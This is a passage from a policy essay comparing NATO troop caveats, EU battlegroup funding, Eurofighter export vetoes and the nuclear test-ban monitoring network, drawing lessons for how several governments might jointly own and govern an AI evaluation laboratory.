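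Some of these figures count restrictions, while others count soldiers or countries, so they don't show whether caveats became more or less common. Researchers have not agreed on what a caveat is, according to *Conceptualizing caveats for political research* (2018).

NATO's leaders tried to reduce these limits. After a summit in Riga in November 2006, NATO announced that about 26,000 of the 32,000 troops were "more useable". France, Germany, Italy and Spain had reportedly promised to send soldiers anywhere in Afghanistan in an emergency, according to RFE/RL's *Some Progress Reported On NATO Afghan Troop Restrictions* (2006). The leaders still had to pledge further reductions at their Bucharest summit in 2008, and even then it was unclear whether Italian and Spanish commanders could send help without first consulting their governments. The Obama administration later persuaded several European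 governments to drop some limits, although the US Marines who went to Helmand province had caveats of their own.

### Three cases

In early 2006 a crowd attacked a small Norwegian base at Meymana, in the north-west. The Norwegians were outgunned and asked for help, but ISAF could not send the nearest troops, mostly Germans, because their governments did not let them leave their assigned areas. British soldiers eventually came from much further away. A senior American general told Auerswald and Saideman that it was "a near thing". Their book dates the attack to the spring, but it was probably the one RFE/RL (2006) reported at the base on 7 February, during protests over newspaper cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad.

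In the summer of 2008, after a mass escape from a prison, ISAF wanted an Afghan army battalion and the French team training it. The French had to call Paris before they could leave their area, so they and the Afghans arrived about 24 hours late. Canadian officers told Saideman and Auerswald that the delay significantly affected an important operation.

German training teams had a stricter limit. When their Afghan battalions left the north to fight elsewhere, the Germans stayed behind, so the Afghans lost their advisers when they most needed help with planning, artillery and air support. German officials said that ISAF had never asked their troops to come to an ally's aid, and that the defence minister could have approved such a request. Officials from allied countries disputed this. Commanders may have stopped asking, as planners at the European Air Transport Command can do when they expect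 a refusal.

### Which governments imposed caveats

Saideman and Auerswald interviewed about 85 officials and officers to find out why some contingents had much more freedom than others. They rated the 16 countries with at least 500 troops in Afghanistan, mainly on whether the troops could leave their region and take part in offensive operations.

| Type of government | Tight caveats | Medium | Medium, then loose | Loose |
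|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | none | Denmark |
| President, single party or minority | Romania, Spain | Australia | Canada, France | Poland, United Kingdom, United States |

In a coalition government, several parties have to agree before troops go abroad, and the least enthusiastic can demand conditions. Removing a condition later takes the same agreement, so conditions tend to last. In Germany, the Bundestag must also approve each deployment. In 2009 the German defence minister loosened the rules on offensive operations, and the parliamentary defence committee was surprised to learn of this months later.

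Presidents and leaders of single-party governments can decide largely alone, so their own experience matters more. Ray Henault, who headed Canada's armed forces until 2005, was influenced by a scandal in Somalia in which Canadian soldiers beat a prisoner to death, and he gave officers in Afghanistan little freedom. His successor, Rick Hillier, had commanded ISAF in 2004 and needed Ottawa's help to overrule a Canadian colonel who would not release troops. Hillier nicknamed the Canadian battalion the "CAN'T BATs". Once in charge, he let officers act first and explain later. France loosened its caveats after Nicolas Sarkozy, who wanted more influence in NATO, became president in 2007.

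The theory has exceptions. Denmark had a coalition government but loose caveats. Canada had a minority government from 2004, which under the theory should have produced compromises, but the opposition parties disagreed too much to impose any limits beyond an end date.

The classification is also open to question. Turkey has had a single-party government since 2002, before NATO took over ISAF, while Australia had a coalition until 2007. If the two swap places in the table, each group has three countries with tight caveats. The groups then differ only in loose caveats, which one of the eight coalitions had by 2009, compared with five of the other eight governments. This still fits the theory, which expects coalitions to impose limits and single leaders to vary. The part about leaders is weaker, because the researchers developed it from the same interviews they use to support it.

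Other explanations, such as public support and the threat of terrorism, fit the caveats less well. Only 21% of Poles and 35% of Britons supported the mission, yet their troops had loose caveats. Support was higher in Germany, at 38%, but German troops had tight caveats. Spain kept tight caveats although terrorists linked to al-Qaeda had killed 191 people in Madrid in 2004. The 2014 book *NATO in Afghanistan*, which draws on more than 250 interviews, reaches the same main conclusion about coalitions.

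### Free-riding or the price of a larger force

Critics saw caveats as a form of free-riding that involved soldiers instead of money. The next table combines the researchers' ratings with the number of troops killed by the end of 2009, from *NATO at War*.

| Country | Caveats | Troops in late 2009 | Killed, 2001–9 | Killed per million inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Loose | 750 | 30 | 5.5 |
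| Canada | Medium, then loose | 2,830 | 138 | 4.1 |
| United Kingdom | Loose | 9,000 | 245 | 4.0 |
| United States | Loose | 31,855 | 947 | 3.1 |
| Netherlands | Medium | 2,160 | 21 | 1.3 |
| Spain | Tight | 1,000 | 22 | 0.5 |
| Poland | Loose | 2,025 | 16 | 0.4 |
| Germany | Tight | 4,245 | 29 | 0.4 |
| Italy | Tight | 2,795 | 20 | 0.3 |

Relative to population, Canada lost about 12 times as many soldiers as Germany. Deaths are a rough measure of burden because they depend heavily on where troops served, which the caveats partly determined. Poland had loose caveats but did not suffer heavy losses. Denmark had the highest losses relative to population, and Estonia, with 1.3 million people, had the second highest, which contradicts the idea that small allies leave the work to large ones.

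The opposing view is that ISAF would have had fewer troops without caveats. According to DW, governments negotiated their red cards at the start of the operation in exchange for their support. Sean Maloney, who had seen caveats cause serious problems in Kabul in 2004, nevertheless told Canada's parliamentary defence committee that they were "completely legitimate, given the nature of the alliance" (transcript on openparliament.ca). Restricted troops were also useful. When a French battalion took over a dangerous area near Kabul in 2008, it freed American units to go south, and German troops in the quieter north presumably spared other allies from stationing soldiers there.

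Whether a caveat was free-riding depends on what the government would have done if its allies had refused to accept it. Nobody can observe that, but research on coalition governments offers some evidence. If a limit was part of the bargain that held a governing coalition together, ISAF could have lost the whole contingent by pressing the government to drop it. The Dutch government fell in 2010 over whether to stay in Afghanistan at all. Where one leader could remove a caveat, as in France and Canada, keeping it was more of a choice, and allies had more reason to press. When one owner of a shared AI laboratory asks for an exemption, the others could likewise consider what it would do if they refused.

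Caveats also reduced the influence of the governments that imposed them. Saideman and Auerswald found that Canada seemed to have more influence in ISAF than Germany, which had more troops, because Canadians would do what commanders asked. Similarly, if one owner of a laboratory restricts its staff, the others may stop consulting it about the tests it won't run.

### The battlegroups' two rules

The EU modelled its battlegroups on a short operation in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2003, which France led with 1,800 troops from 12 member states. In 2004 the governments agreed to keep two battlegroups on standby for six months at a time, ready to deploy within five to ten days. Meyer, van Osch and Reykers obtained planning papers from that year for *From EU Battlegroups to Rapid Deployment Capacity* (2024). In those papers, planners treated 1,500 troops as the minimum for a battlegroup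 and argued for keeping more than two groups on standby, partly in case a government vetoed the use of its own troops. The governments instead made 1,500 troops and two groups the maximum.

The battlegroups became fully operational on 1 January 2007, according to EUISS's *EU Battlegroups*. As of November 2024, the EU had never deployed one (Finabel, 2024), and there is no public report of a deployment since.

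Sending a battlegroup takes a unanimous decision by the Council of the EU (Eurocorps' *EU Battlegroups*). Once the Council has agreed, the states on duty can't opt out, so a reluctant government has to block the decision.

The states on duty also pay most of an operation's cost. For many years a common fund called Athena, to which members contributed roughly according to national income, covered about 5–10%. The countries that sent troops paid for the rest, including extra pay, transport, fuel, ammunition and lost equipment. In May 2015, Bruxelles2 (2015) judged that the Greek, Italian and Spanish-led battlegroups due on standby would struggle to deploy because of their budgets. France had so many soldiers committed elsewhere that one officer didn't know where to find another 1,500.

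### Crises in which battlegroups stayed at home

Observers expected the EU to consider sending a battlegroup to Côte d'Ivoire in 2011 after election violence, to Mali in 2013 as insurgents advanced, and to the Central African Republic in 2013–14. Meyer and colleagues give much the same explanation for why it sent none in each case. Most governments saw these crises as French problems, expected no large or immediate harm to themselves, and could leave the response to states acting outside the EU. France sent its own troops to all three countries.

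Kabul in August 2021 was different because many European governments had people to evacuate. Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, complained that Europeans had been unable to send 6,000 soldiers to secure the airport. That would have taken four battlegroups, and the EU had planned for two at most. Meyer and colleagues don't think an EU operation there was realistic, but the evacuation helped Borrell argue for a larger force.

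Governments' explanations for not deploying their battlegroups are unreliable. States on duty often gave military reasons why their battlegroup didn't suit a crisis, though they could have solved the problems they named. Other governments rarely criticised them because they feared harming EU unity and support for future missions.

A government that doesn't volunteer for battlegroup duty never has to explain why its soldiers aren't going. Gaps in the rota began in 2012, and by June 2022 internal EU documents showed no battlegroup for the second half of 2023.

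### Separating the veto from the bill

Suppose a mission costs €270 million and is worth €20 million to each of the 27 member states, or €540 million in total. All 27 split 10% of the cost equally, and the three states that supply the battlegroup split the rest. Each of the three then pays €82 million, for a net loss of €62 million, while each of the other 24 pays €1 million, for a net gain of €19 million. The three would therefore veto a mission that benefits the EU as a whole. They would break even only if common funding covered about 88% of the cost.

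Abolishing the veto would not solve this, because the other 24 could outvote the three and leave them with the bill. Governments would respond by staying off the rota, as many already do. On these figures, paying the whole bill in common would cost each state €10 million and leave all 27 better off. A government could still block the mission for other reasons, such as a dislike of intervening in Africa. By the same calculation used for the laboratory's ten owners, if each of the 27 governments independently approved nine times in ten, all would agree only about 6% of the time, though in practice they influence one another.

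The EU has launched other military operations even though they required unanimity and the participating states paid most of the costs, so neither rule is enough to prevent a deployment. EA WorldView points out that the tasks were often too large for a battlegroup, but the way countries came to take part probably matters more. In an ordinary operation, governments that care about the crisis volunteer and accept the cost. The battlegroup rota is set long before anyone knows where the crisis will be. Greece might be on duty when the crisis is in Mali, and have little reason to pay for a war that matters far more to France.

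The battlegroups have never been deployed, so there are no successes to compare with the failures, and the effects of the cost rule and national vetoes can't be measured separately. Meyer and colleagues consider political reluctance the main cause. OSW's *The EU Rapid Deployment Capacity* (2024) agrees, but also lists finance and missing transport and reconnaissance. Opponents of common funding made the same argument in a 2014 review of Athena. But a government's reluctance depends partly on what a mission will cost it, and the examples in the research mostly concern states on duty looking for reasons not to deploy. The cost rule has therefore probably done more damage than vetoes by states that weren't going to send anyone, although even full funding would not compensate a government for dead soldiers.

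The owners of an AI laboratory could easily repeat the mistake. If they took turns running urgent tests, each paid for the tests it ran, and a model arrived that was unusually expensive to test, the state on duty would have a reason to decide that the model didn't need testing. Paying for urgent tests from a common budget would remove that reason.

### The reforms since 2021

The European Peace Facility, a fund outside the EU's ordinary budget, replaced Athena and raised the jointly funded share of an operation's costs to about 10–15%. In the example, an increase from 10% to 15% lowers the bill for each state on duty from €82 million to €78 million, so each would still lose heavily by deploying. Member states worry most about costs they can't plan for, such as ammunition and lost equipment, and the countries that send troops still pay most of these. Military aid for Ukraine has also strained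 the fund.

In 2022 the member states agreed to build a Rapid Deployment Capacity of up to 5,000 troops by 2025, based on modified battlegroups. It adds air and naval units, and its planners prepare for evacuating people and for the first phase of stabilising a country. The member states also doubled the standard standby period to a year, so each country's turn exposes it to the cost of a crisis for twice as long. According to OSW, some governments were slow to commit resources because the force concentrates on Europe's south and competes with NATO's plans.

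The new force met its deadline, at least formally, when Eurocorps, a multinational military headquarters, went on standby on 1 July 2025 to command its battlegroup within ten days of a decision (Eurocorps' *European Battle Group 2025 (EUBG)* (2025)). Better planning and a live exercise paid for from the common fund should make a deployment easier to carry out, but they change little about who pays for it.

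The EU may also make more use of Article 44 of the Treaty on European Union, which lets the Council hand a mission to a group of willing member states. This would address the rota's weakness, because the countries that care about a crisis could plan and run the operation themselves. All member states would still have to agree before it began.

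## Export vetoes over the Eurofighter

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain build the Eurofighter Typhoon combat aircraft together, and all four fly it. Any of them can stop another from selling it to a country outside the group. For over five years, Germany refused to let Britain sell more Typhoons to Saudi Arabia, and it held up a sale to Turkey until July 2025. A government that blocks an EU battlegroup prevents a joint operation, whereas Germany used its vetoes over these exports to stop or delay sales that would not have involved its soldiers.

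### How four countries build one aircraft

The programme began in 1986 and the first Typhoon entered service in 2003, according to *The Eurofighter Consortium's Development of the Typhoon Fighter Aircraft* (Warren, 2022). By the end of 2022 customers had ordered 682 aircraft. Five export customers had ordered 151 of these, more than a fifth, so the partners depend on foreign sales to keep production going. Total orders have since passed 769, according to Eurofighter's *The Programme*. Airbus, BAE Systems and Leonardo manage the suppliers, and NETMA, a NATO agency, deals with the three companies for the four governments.

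Each country's share of the work followed the number of aircraft it planned to buy. Britain planned to buy 232, and its factories make about 37% of every Typhoon, whoever buys it. Britain later ordered only 184 and passed 24 of those to Saudi Arabia. A clause in the 1997 production agreement capped what each government could have to pay, and Britain declared that it did not have to buy the rest, according to FlightGlobal. Governments therefore had a reason to announce large orders, which would bring them more work at a capped cost.

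The partners' agreement lets them stop exports. In 1994 a British defence minister told parliament that a general memorandum between the four governments covered sales to other countries (Hansard (1994)). During the development phase, companies had to inform all four governments before a sale, and the governments could forbid it or attach conditions. AFP's *Germany ready to sell Eurofighter jets to Saudi Arabia* (2024) still described each of the four as able to veto deals.

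A partner can also refuse to supply its parts. BAE assembles the Saudi and Turkish aircraft in Britain, but all four countries make components. A question tabled in the Bundestag about an earlier Saudi sale listed dozens of German suppliers, including Liebherr and Rohde & Schwarz. Parts normally cross borders under standing licences, so officials don't have to approve every shipment. Britain's licence allows firms to send components for Typhoons that will end up in Saudi Arabia or Turkey. If Germany declines to license its parts for a particular buyer, Britain is left with an unfinished aircraft. Germany's withdrawal of its radar crews had a similar effect, but a commander could find other crews within weeks, while a new supplier of a flight-critical part would need fresh certification.

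### The Saudi order

Saudi Arabia received 72 Typhoons between 2009 and 2017. On 9 March 2018 it signed a memorandum of intent with Britain for 48 more, as BAE Systems' *Memorandum of Intent between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the UK* (2018) announced. That October, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul, and Germany stopped issuing new arms licences for the kingdom. The parties in Germany's governing coalition had also promised each other not to arm countries fighting in Yemen, where Saudi Arabia had led a military intervention since 2015. Dropping that promise could have endangered the government.

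In February 2019 the British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, asked Germany to exempt joint programmes. The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, refused, according to Defense News' *European dispute over arms exports tests Germany's stance of nein* (2019). The next German coalition kept the ban on arms for countries involved in the Yemen war. In July 2023 Chancellor Olaf Scholz again ruled out an early decision on the Typhoons, although Germany had by then approved military transport aircraft for the United Arab Emirates, which had also fought in Yemen. Otten, Lucassen and other members of the opposition AfD party raised this difference in a parliamentary question, *Eurofighter-Kauf Saudi-Arabiens bei Großbritannien*, and asked whether Germany might owe Britain damages for the lost sale.

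Germany lifted its veto on the sale of Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia in January 2024. The foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, said in Israel that the Hamas attack of October 2023 had changed the Middle East completely, and the government praised Saudi Arabia's "constructive approach" to the war that followed. Baerbock's Green Party had been the main opponent of the sale, according to European Security & Defence's *Berlin lifts KSA Typhoon veto* (2024). Germany had refused the sale because of the murder of Jamal Khashoggi and the war in Yemen, and it relented because of Saudi conduct during the war in Gaza. A buyer or partner could hardly have predicted either decision from a rule about fighter aircraft.

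Saudi Arabia had still not ordered the aircraft in February 2026. It wanted 54 fighters and was also considering the American F-15EX and the French Rafale, which France can export without another country's approval. BAE was offering to assemble Typhoons in Saudi Arabia, according to FlightGlobal's *BAE officials upbeat over follow-on Typhoon prospect with Saudi Arabia*. In September the US State Department approved a possible $24.3 billion sale of 48 F-35s to the kingdom, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Department of States approves potential $24.3 billion sale* (2026). Earlier that year, BAE's head in Saudi Arabia had argued that the Typhoon and the F-35 complement each other.

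The German veto's effect on the sale is hard to judge. Saudi Arabia also delayed the contract by asking for different equipment in the new aircraft, according to Times Aerospace's *Germany stalls Saudi Typhoons*, and it has not placed an order in the nearly three years since the German block ended. But the block gave competitors five years to make their own offers, and Britain, which once had a signed statement of intent, now has to compete for the order.

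### The Turkish order

Turkey's interest in the Typhoon became public in 2022, while its F-16 talks with the United States dragged on. Germany blocked the sale because of tensions between Turkey and Greece. In early 2024 the United States backed the F-16 sale. RAND's *Lessons for Industrial Resilience* (2024) predicted that this would disappoint the Eurofighter partners, whose differing export controls and complicated institutions made it harder for them to compete. Later that year Turkey settled on 40 F-16s for $7 billion, although disagreements about price continued.

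On 23 July 2025 Germany's Federal Security Council, a committee of ministers that decides disputed arms exports, approved the export of 40 Typhoons to Turkey. Britain and Turkey signed a preliminary agreement the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *UK, Turkey Sign Eurofighter Deal After Germany Gives Nod* (2025). In October Turkey bought 20, with an option for more. The British government values the deal at £8 billion, including the £5.4 billion BAE announced for the aircraft, weapons and integration work. The weapons include the Meteor air-to-air missile, which Germany had blocked from export to Saudi Arabia in 2019.

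BAE expects the order to extend Typhoon production into the 2030s, according to *Typhoon aircraft deal signed between United Kingdom and Türkiye* (Taylor, 2025). The company and the British government both say that it supports 20,000 British jobs, including those at suppliers, though both have reason to give a high figure. The other three partners also gain work, since they make 63% of each aircraft. In September 2026 Turkish pilots were about to start training in Britain, and in November BAE began assembling the first Turkish front fuselage, according to *BAE starts front-fuselage assembly for Türkiye’s first Typhoon* (Singsit, 2026). BAE is due to deliver six aircraft in 2030, eight in 2031 and six in 2032.

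Turkey wanted aircraft sooner, so it also planned to buy 12 used Typhoons from Qatar and 12 from Oman. The agreement with Britain allows this, but in October 2026 Turkey was still waiting for a contract with Qatar, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Turkey to buy Eurofighter Typhoon jets from Qatar, waiting for sale contract*. *Παρουσιάστηκε το τουρκικό Eurofighter με πυραύλους Meteor* (Μαζανίτης, 2026), a Greek account, attributes Qatar's hesitation to Turkey's stance in the war with Iran. It adds that Qatar would need French and British consent to pass on its SCALP cruise missiles. Countries that make a weapon can thus keep a say over it after selling it.

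### The understanding of 1972

France and Germany had tried to limit such refusals long before. Their defence ministers, Michel Debré and Helmut Schmidt, made an agreement that Germany signed in December 1971 and France in February 1972. Under it, neither country could oppose the other's exports of jointly made weapons except in exceptional circumstances.

According to *L'ombre d'un doute* (Géhin and Quéau, 2021), the agreement covered only seven projects then under way and did not make clear which circumstances were exceptional. These weaknesses mattered little for a long time because German governments chose to cooperate. *Folgen, Auswirkungen und Gestaltungsmöglichkeiten internationaler Abkommen für eine restriktive deutsche Rüstungsexportpolitik* (Brzoska and Küchle, 2002), a study for the Bundestag, found that German governments had regularly put cooperation above their own export rules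 in government projects. Under export principles adopted in 2000, Germany would seek a right to be consulted in new agreements, but its partners could still overrule its objections.

German policy then became stricter in practice. In 2012 and 2014 Germany stopped its firms from supplying parts for French armoured vehicles bound for two countries, one of them Saudi Arabia. The old agreement probably didn't cover these vehicles, because they were French products with German components. The 2019 Meteor dispute was about the missile's propulsion system, which a German subsidiary of its maker, MBDA, supplied. Janes reported that Saudi Arabia had signed a $1.1 billion contract for Meteor.

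### The 20% threshold

In October 2019 France and Germany replaced the old understanding with new rules. Spain joined them in a 2021 treaty, which entered into force in June 2022, and Britain acceded on 5 December 2025. Italy, the fourth Eurofighter partner, is not a party, according to the entry for the *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

The best-known rule applies when a company in one country puts another country's parts into its own product. If the parts are worth less than 20% of the finished system, leaving out spare parts, maintenance, training and repairs, the country supplying them must license them without delay, and the seller's country alone judges whether the buyer is acceptable. Suppose a French firm sells an armoured vehicle for €5 million. If its German parts are worth €600,000, or 12% of the price, Germany must license them.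 If they are worth €1.2 million, or 24%, Germany applies its own export policy. Since the 1990s, Germany had already presumed approval for parts below about a fifth of a product's value if the customer was in the EU or NATO.

The treaty counts each country's share separately. A French manufacturer could buy 19% of a system from each of Germany, Spain and Britain, and make only 43% itself, without giving any of the three a normal right to block. The manufacturer also has a reason to stop buying from a country whose share is approaching 20%. The rule protects small suppliers from being dropped but may discourage manufacturers from using larger ones.

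The threshold rule does not cover guns, ammunition, missiles, tank turrets and chassis, aircraft engines and complete combat airframes, among other items. Governments quarrel most over these goods. A partner below the threshold may still refuse an export that "compromises its direct interests or its national security".

The Eurofighter falls under a different article because the treaty treats programmes run jointly by governments separately. The UK government's *Guidance on Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2026) confirms that this article can cover existing programmes. The size of a partner's share is irrelevant under this article. A government must tell its partners about a possible sale well before formal negotiations. A partner has two months to object, and may do so only on the same two grounds, direct interests or national security. If it objects, it must join high-level talks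 at once and try to propose alternatives.

Britain's export-control office expects this to stop partners from blocking joint exports on "purely political grounds". It is doubtful that it would have saved the Saudi sale. Germany could have argued that arming a party to the Yemen war harmed its direct interests, and the treaty does not define that term or say who decides. Géhin and Quéau called the 2019 version as much an agreement to disagree as a step towards common policy. But Germany would have found it harder to keep refusing for five years if it had been required to explain, in person and within two months, how a journalist's murder affected its own security.

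No Eurofighter dispute has yet tested the treaty, because Britain joined after Germany had already released both sales. There is also little evidence on the 20% rule, and there appears to be no public count of the exports allowed under it. The German industry association BDLI complained publicly that the Franco-German agreement gave companies too little guidance on how to use the rule. Britain did not issue a general licence for exports under the threshold until 2026.

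### Responsibility for how weapons are used

Defenders of the veto base their case on what the aircraft is for. According to a 2019 paper from BAKS, Germany's federal academy for security policy, governments should judge arms sales by criteria similar to those for using force, and joint projects should serve first to avoid harmful exports. On this view, Germany shares responsibility for how a Typhoon is used in Yemen, even if a British company sold it. The GKKE, a joint body of Germany's Protestant and Catholic churches, asked the German government to refuse every export licence for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, including those for parts used in European projects.

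Partners read the same rules differently, so relying on them to be equally careful doesn't work well. EU countries have agreed to consider whether a buyer might use weapons to violate humanitarian law, but no EU court enforces this. In 2018 France issued 159 arms export licences for Saudi Arabia and Germany issued 15. Differences in what the two industries sell explain part of the gap. Still, if Germany gave up its veto, German components would go wherever the most permissive partner allowed. Brzoska and Küchle pointed out that these exports could include weapons made mostly of German parts.

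The benefits of the refused exports are also uncertain. A study by the German research institute SWP (2025) found that German arms exports outside the EU and NATO from 2010 to 2022 had mixed results for aims such as stability and influence. This weakens the claim that a refusal gives up much influence abroad. But there is little evidence that the veto changed how Saudi Arabia fought. Saudi Arabia kept its 72 Typhoons, and the German ban did not cover deliveries under existing licences.

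The French ambassador in Berlin, Anne-Marie Descôtes, also objected that blocking Meteor could not have protected Yemeni civilians from bombing, because the missile can hit only aircraft. That argument doesn't apply to the Typhoon, which can attack targets on the ground.

### Building without the partner that refuses

Descôtes (2019) made the fullest case against the veto in *Vom „German-free“ zum gegenseitigen Vertrauen*. Even a German seal or switch could give Berlin a say over a French product, and some licences took more than a year, so companies paid penalties or lost contracts. As a result, they were increasingly choosing "German-free" designs. Descôtes also argued that Europeans could have any two of a competitive arms industry, limited defence budgets and unilateral export bans, but not all three.

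Descôtes gave no count of products redesigned without German parts, and represented a government that wanted the rules relaxed. Individual cases partly support the claim. Germany's Saudi ban halved employment at Nicolas Industrie, a small French maker of heavy tractors, according to French press reports. The company supplied the German firm Rheinmetall, so a veto can hurt a partner's firms even when the main contractor is in the country imposing it. In the Meteor case, Janes reported that the options included substituting components and cancelling orders.

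Britain threatened in 2023 to push Germany out of Typhoon production so that it could sell the aircraft to Saudi Arabia, according to the Kyiv Post, but it did not do so. Aviation Week's *German Government No Longer Opposing British Sale Of Eurofighters To Saudi Arabia* noted that replacing the German parts would have added certification costs and time. German manufacturers also lobbied Berlin to relent because they would have lost work. A partner is thus hard to remove from an existing aircraft, and export disputes are more likely to damage cooperation on the next one. Britain and Italy are now developing their next fighter with Japan, without Germany or Spain, and Saudi Arabia has shown interest in joining. Export policy may have been one of many influences on Britain and Italy's choice of partners.

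### A veto over somebody else's use

Germany was making decisions about its own people when it took its soldiers off radar aircraft or kept them in northern Afghanistan, but its refusal to allow the Typhoon export limited what Saudi pilots could fly and what a British company could sell. The German air force still had every aircraft it had ordered, so most of the harm fell on others.

A shared AI laboratory would not normally give its owners this kind of veto, because it tests models and doesn't make them. An owner could withhold staff or computers, but a developer could still sell the model elsewhere. A government has this power when it controls something the product needs, as the United States did when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026. The owners could also create a veto by agreeing that no model may go to any country without joint approval.

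They would then need to limit objections, and the treaty's "direct interests" test would separate two kinds fairly well. A state has a direct interest in who else gets a model that could attack its water pumps from abroad. Its claim would be weaker under the treaty's wording if it only disapproved of how a distant government might use the model for surveillance, although Germany gave a similar reason for blocking Eurofighter sales to Saudi Arabia.

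## The global monitoring network for nuclear tests

The 187 countries that have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty jointly fund a worldwide network of stations that monitors for nuclear explosions. They all receive the data, and each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. This is the closest existing arrangement between states to a jointly owned evaluation laboratory. The Eurofighter partners, by contrast, share production of the aircraft, so each can block the others' exports.

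The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, in September 1996, but it has never entered into force. Until it does, a Preparatory Commission of all the signatories runs the network from Vienna. People usually call the Commission the CTBTO, after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization that would replace it.

### What the stations detect

The network uses four technologies, according to a CTBTO fact sheet (2026). Seismic stations record shock waves in the ground. Hydroacoustic stations pick up sound waves in the oceans, and infrasound stations pick up sound too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles from the air, and some also collect gases such as xenon. The first three technologies can show when and where something exploded, but only radioactivity can show that the explosion was nuclear.

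The next table shows the state of the network at the end of 2025, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Certified stations meet the agreed technical standards.

| Type of station | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 |
| Total | 321 | 293 |

Another 16 laboratories, 14 of them certified, analyse radioactive samples. In all, 89 countries host or will host part of the network.

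The members share a budget, but under the treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), host countries own and operate the stations, under the authority of the secretariat in Vienna. The jointly owned part is the secretariat, which has about 325 staff and includes the data centre.

The common budget pays to build and run most stations, but host countries must pay to maintain the auxiliary seismic stations. The CTBTO says this is a significant challenge for developing countries without their own maintenance programme. The EU, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have paid for some of this work instead, and in 2025 two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan resumed operations. The EU's battlegroups have a similar problem, because the countries that supply the assets pay most of the costs.

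### What every member receives

Primary seismic stations send data continuously to the data centre in Vienna, and auxiliary stations send it on request. Software at the centre produces a first list of events, which analysts check and correct. In 2025 a committee of member states agreed that a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, should produce that first list.

Members get the raw recordings, lists of detected signals, and bulletins that give each event's location and the uncertainty of the estimate. All this is free under the treaty's protocol, reprinted in CTBTO (2023). A member can also ask the experts in Vienna to examine a particular event. The result counts as that member's own work, but all other members can see it.

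Equal access to the data is of little use to a government without staff to analyse it. Since 2022, 17 signatories have set up or revived national data centres, and 19 have received equipment from the test-ban treaty organisation in Vienna, which also supplies free analysis software. With these resources, a government that distrusts the official analysis can redo it from the raw recordings. Kenya's AI institute had no comparable independence in 2025, when Singapore ran the tasks that Kenya had written.

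### Evidence without a verdict

Under the protocol, the centre's bulletins are "without prejudice to final judgements" about what an event was. Those judgements belong to the member states.

Earthquakes and mining blasts vastly outnumber nuclear tests, so the centre screens out events that look non-nuclear, using agreed criteria such as depth and the ratio between two kinds of seismic wave. An earthquake 40 kilometres down, for example, is far deeper than anyone could bury a bomb. The bulletin includes a score for how well each event fits the criteria, and members still receive the full list of events. A member can also ask the centre to apply that member's own criteria for free.

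The five owners of the AI laboratory could do something similar. They might all accept that a model broke into pump software in 30 of 100 attempts, while the laboratory flagged more than 5 break-ins for the government worried about its water supply and more than 40 for the others. They would not have to agree on a common threshold before the test.

### The North Korean test of 3 September 2017

At 03:30 UTC, 36 seismic stations recorded a shock from the area of North Korea's test site. Members could see the data immediately and the first automatic analysis about an hour later, according to CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017). More refined automatic results followed within four hours and again within six. The first magnitude estimate was 5.8.

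That day the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, announced that over 100 stations were contributing to the analysis and that staff were preparing to brief the member states. His statement (CTBTO, 2017) used the words "if confirmed", although North Korea soon announced that it had tested a nuclear weapon.

The analysts issued their reviewed bulletin on 5 September, using data from 41 primary and 90 auxiliary seismic stations, two hydroacoustic stations and one infrasound station. They raised the magnitude to 6.1 and narrowed the location to 109 square kilometres, about a ninth of the largest area the treaty would let inspectors search. They found the signal consistent with a man-made explosion. A smaller shock eight and a half minutes afterwards was not an explosion, and later evidence suggested that the underground cavity had collapsed.

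The stations still had to find radioactivity, because the CTBTO does not classify an explosion as nuclear without it. After North Korea's test of February 2013, the CTBTO had detected xenon about 55 days later, and no other organisation detected any, according to Scoop's *CTBTO on the unusual seismic event detected in DRPK*. In 2017 staff sent laboratories three samples from Ussuriysk, a Russian station downwind of the test site. They also analysed a few raised gas readings from mid-October (Kalinowski, Liu and colleagues, 2018). In April 2018 the CTBTO reported that it had detected no radioactivity from the 2017 test.

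By the CTBTO's own standard, the network never confirmed North Korea's largest test as nuclear. Governments did not need to wait for confirmation, because North Korea had announced the test and the event's size and location fitted that claim. The UN Security Council heard a briefing on 4 September. Zerbo condemned the "announced nuclear test" the same day, according to CTBTO's *Remarks by the Executive Secretary at the Resumed Forty-Eighth Session* (2017). He was taking a political position as head of a technical body, but his careful wording relied on North Korea's announcement, not on the stations' data.

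This separation protects the scientists, who never have to certify a conclusion that a powerful member rejects. It also helps a government that would rather not react, because it can point out that nobody has confirmed a nuclear test. In 2017 that hardly mattered, since North Korea was boasting about the test. A small explosion that the suspected country denied would be a much harder case.

### Thirty votes for an inspection

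To settle such cases, the treaty would let any member request an on-site inspection on another member's territory. An Executive Council of 51 states would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 would have to vote in favour, so an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against. Most other important Council decisions would need two thirds of all its members, or 34 votes.

Six regions hold between seven and ten seats each. The three largest hold 29 together, so an inspection would need support from at least four regions. No two regions could block an inspection, because that takes 22 seats and they would have at most 20.

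The inspected country could not refuse an inspection. The team would have to arrive within six days of the request and could not include citizens of the requesting or inspected country. The inspected country could shield sensitive sites unrelated to the inspection. A member that made a frivolous request might have to pay for the preparations or temporarily lose the right to request inspections.

An inspection would need 30 votes to start, so it would not begin if 29 members favoured it and 22 opposed it. Once it had begun, the team would report within 25 days and carry on unless 26 members voted to stop it. If 30 members had approved the inspection, 21 had opposed it, and four of the 30 later changed their minds, the 25 opponents would be too few to stop it. The owners of an AI laboratory could use the same voting rules for a long evaluation, making it harder to stop a test than to refuse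 to begin one.

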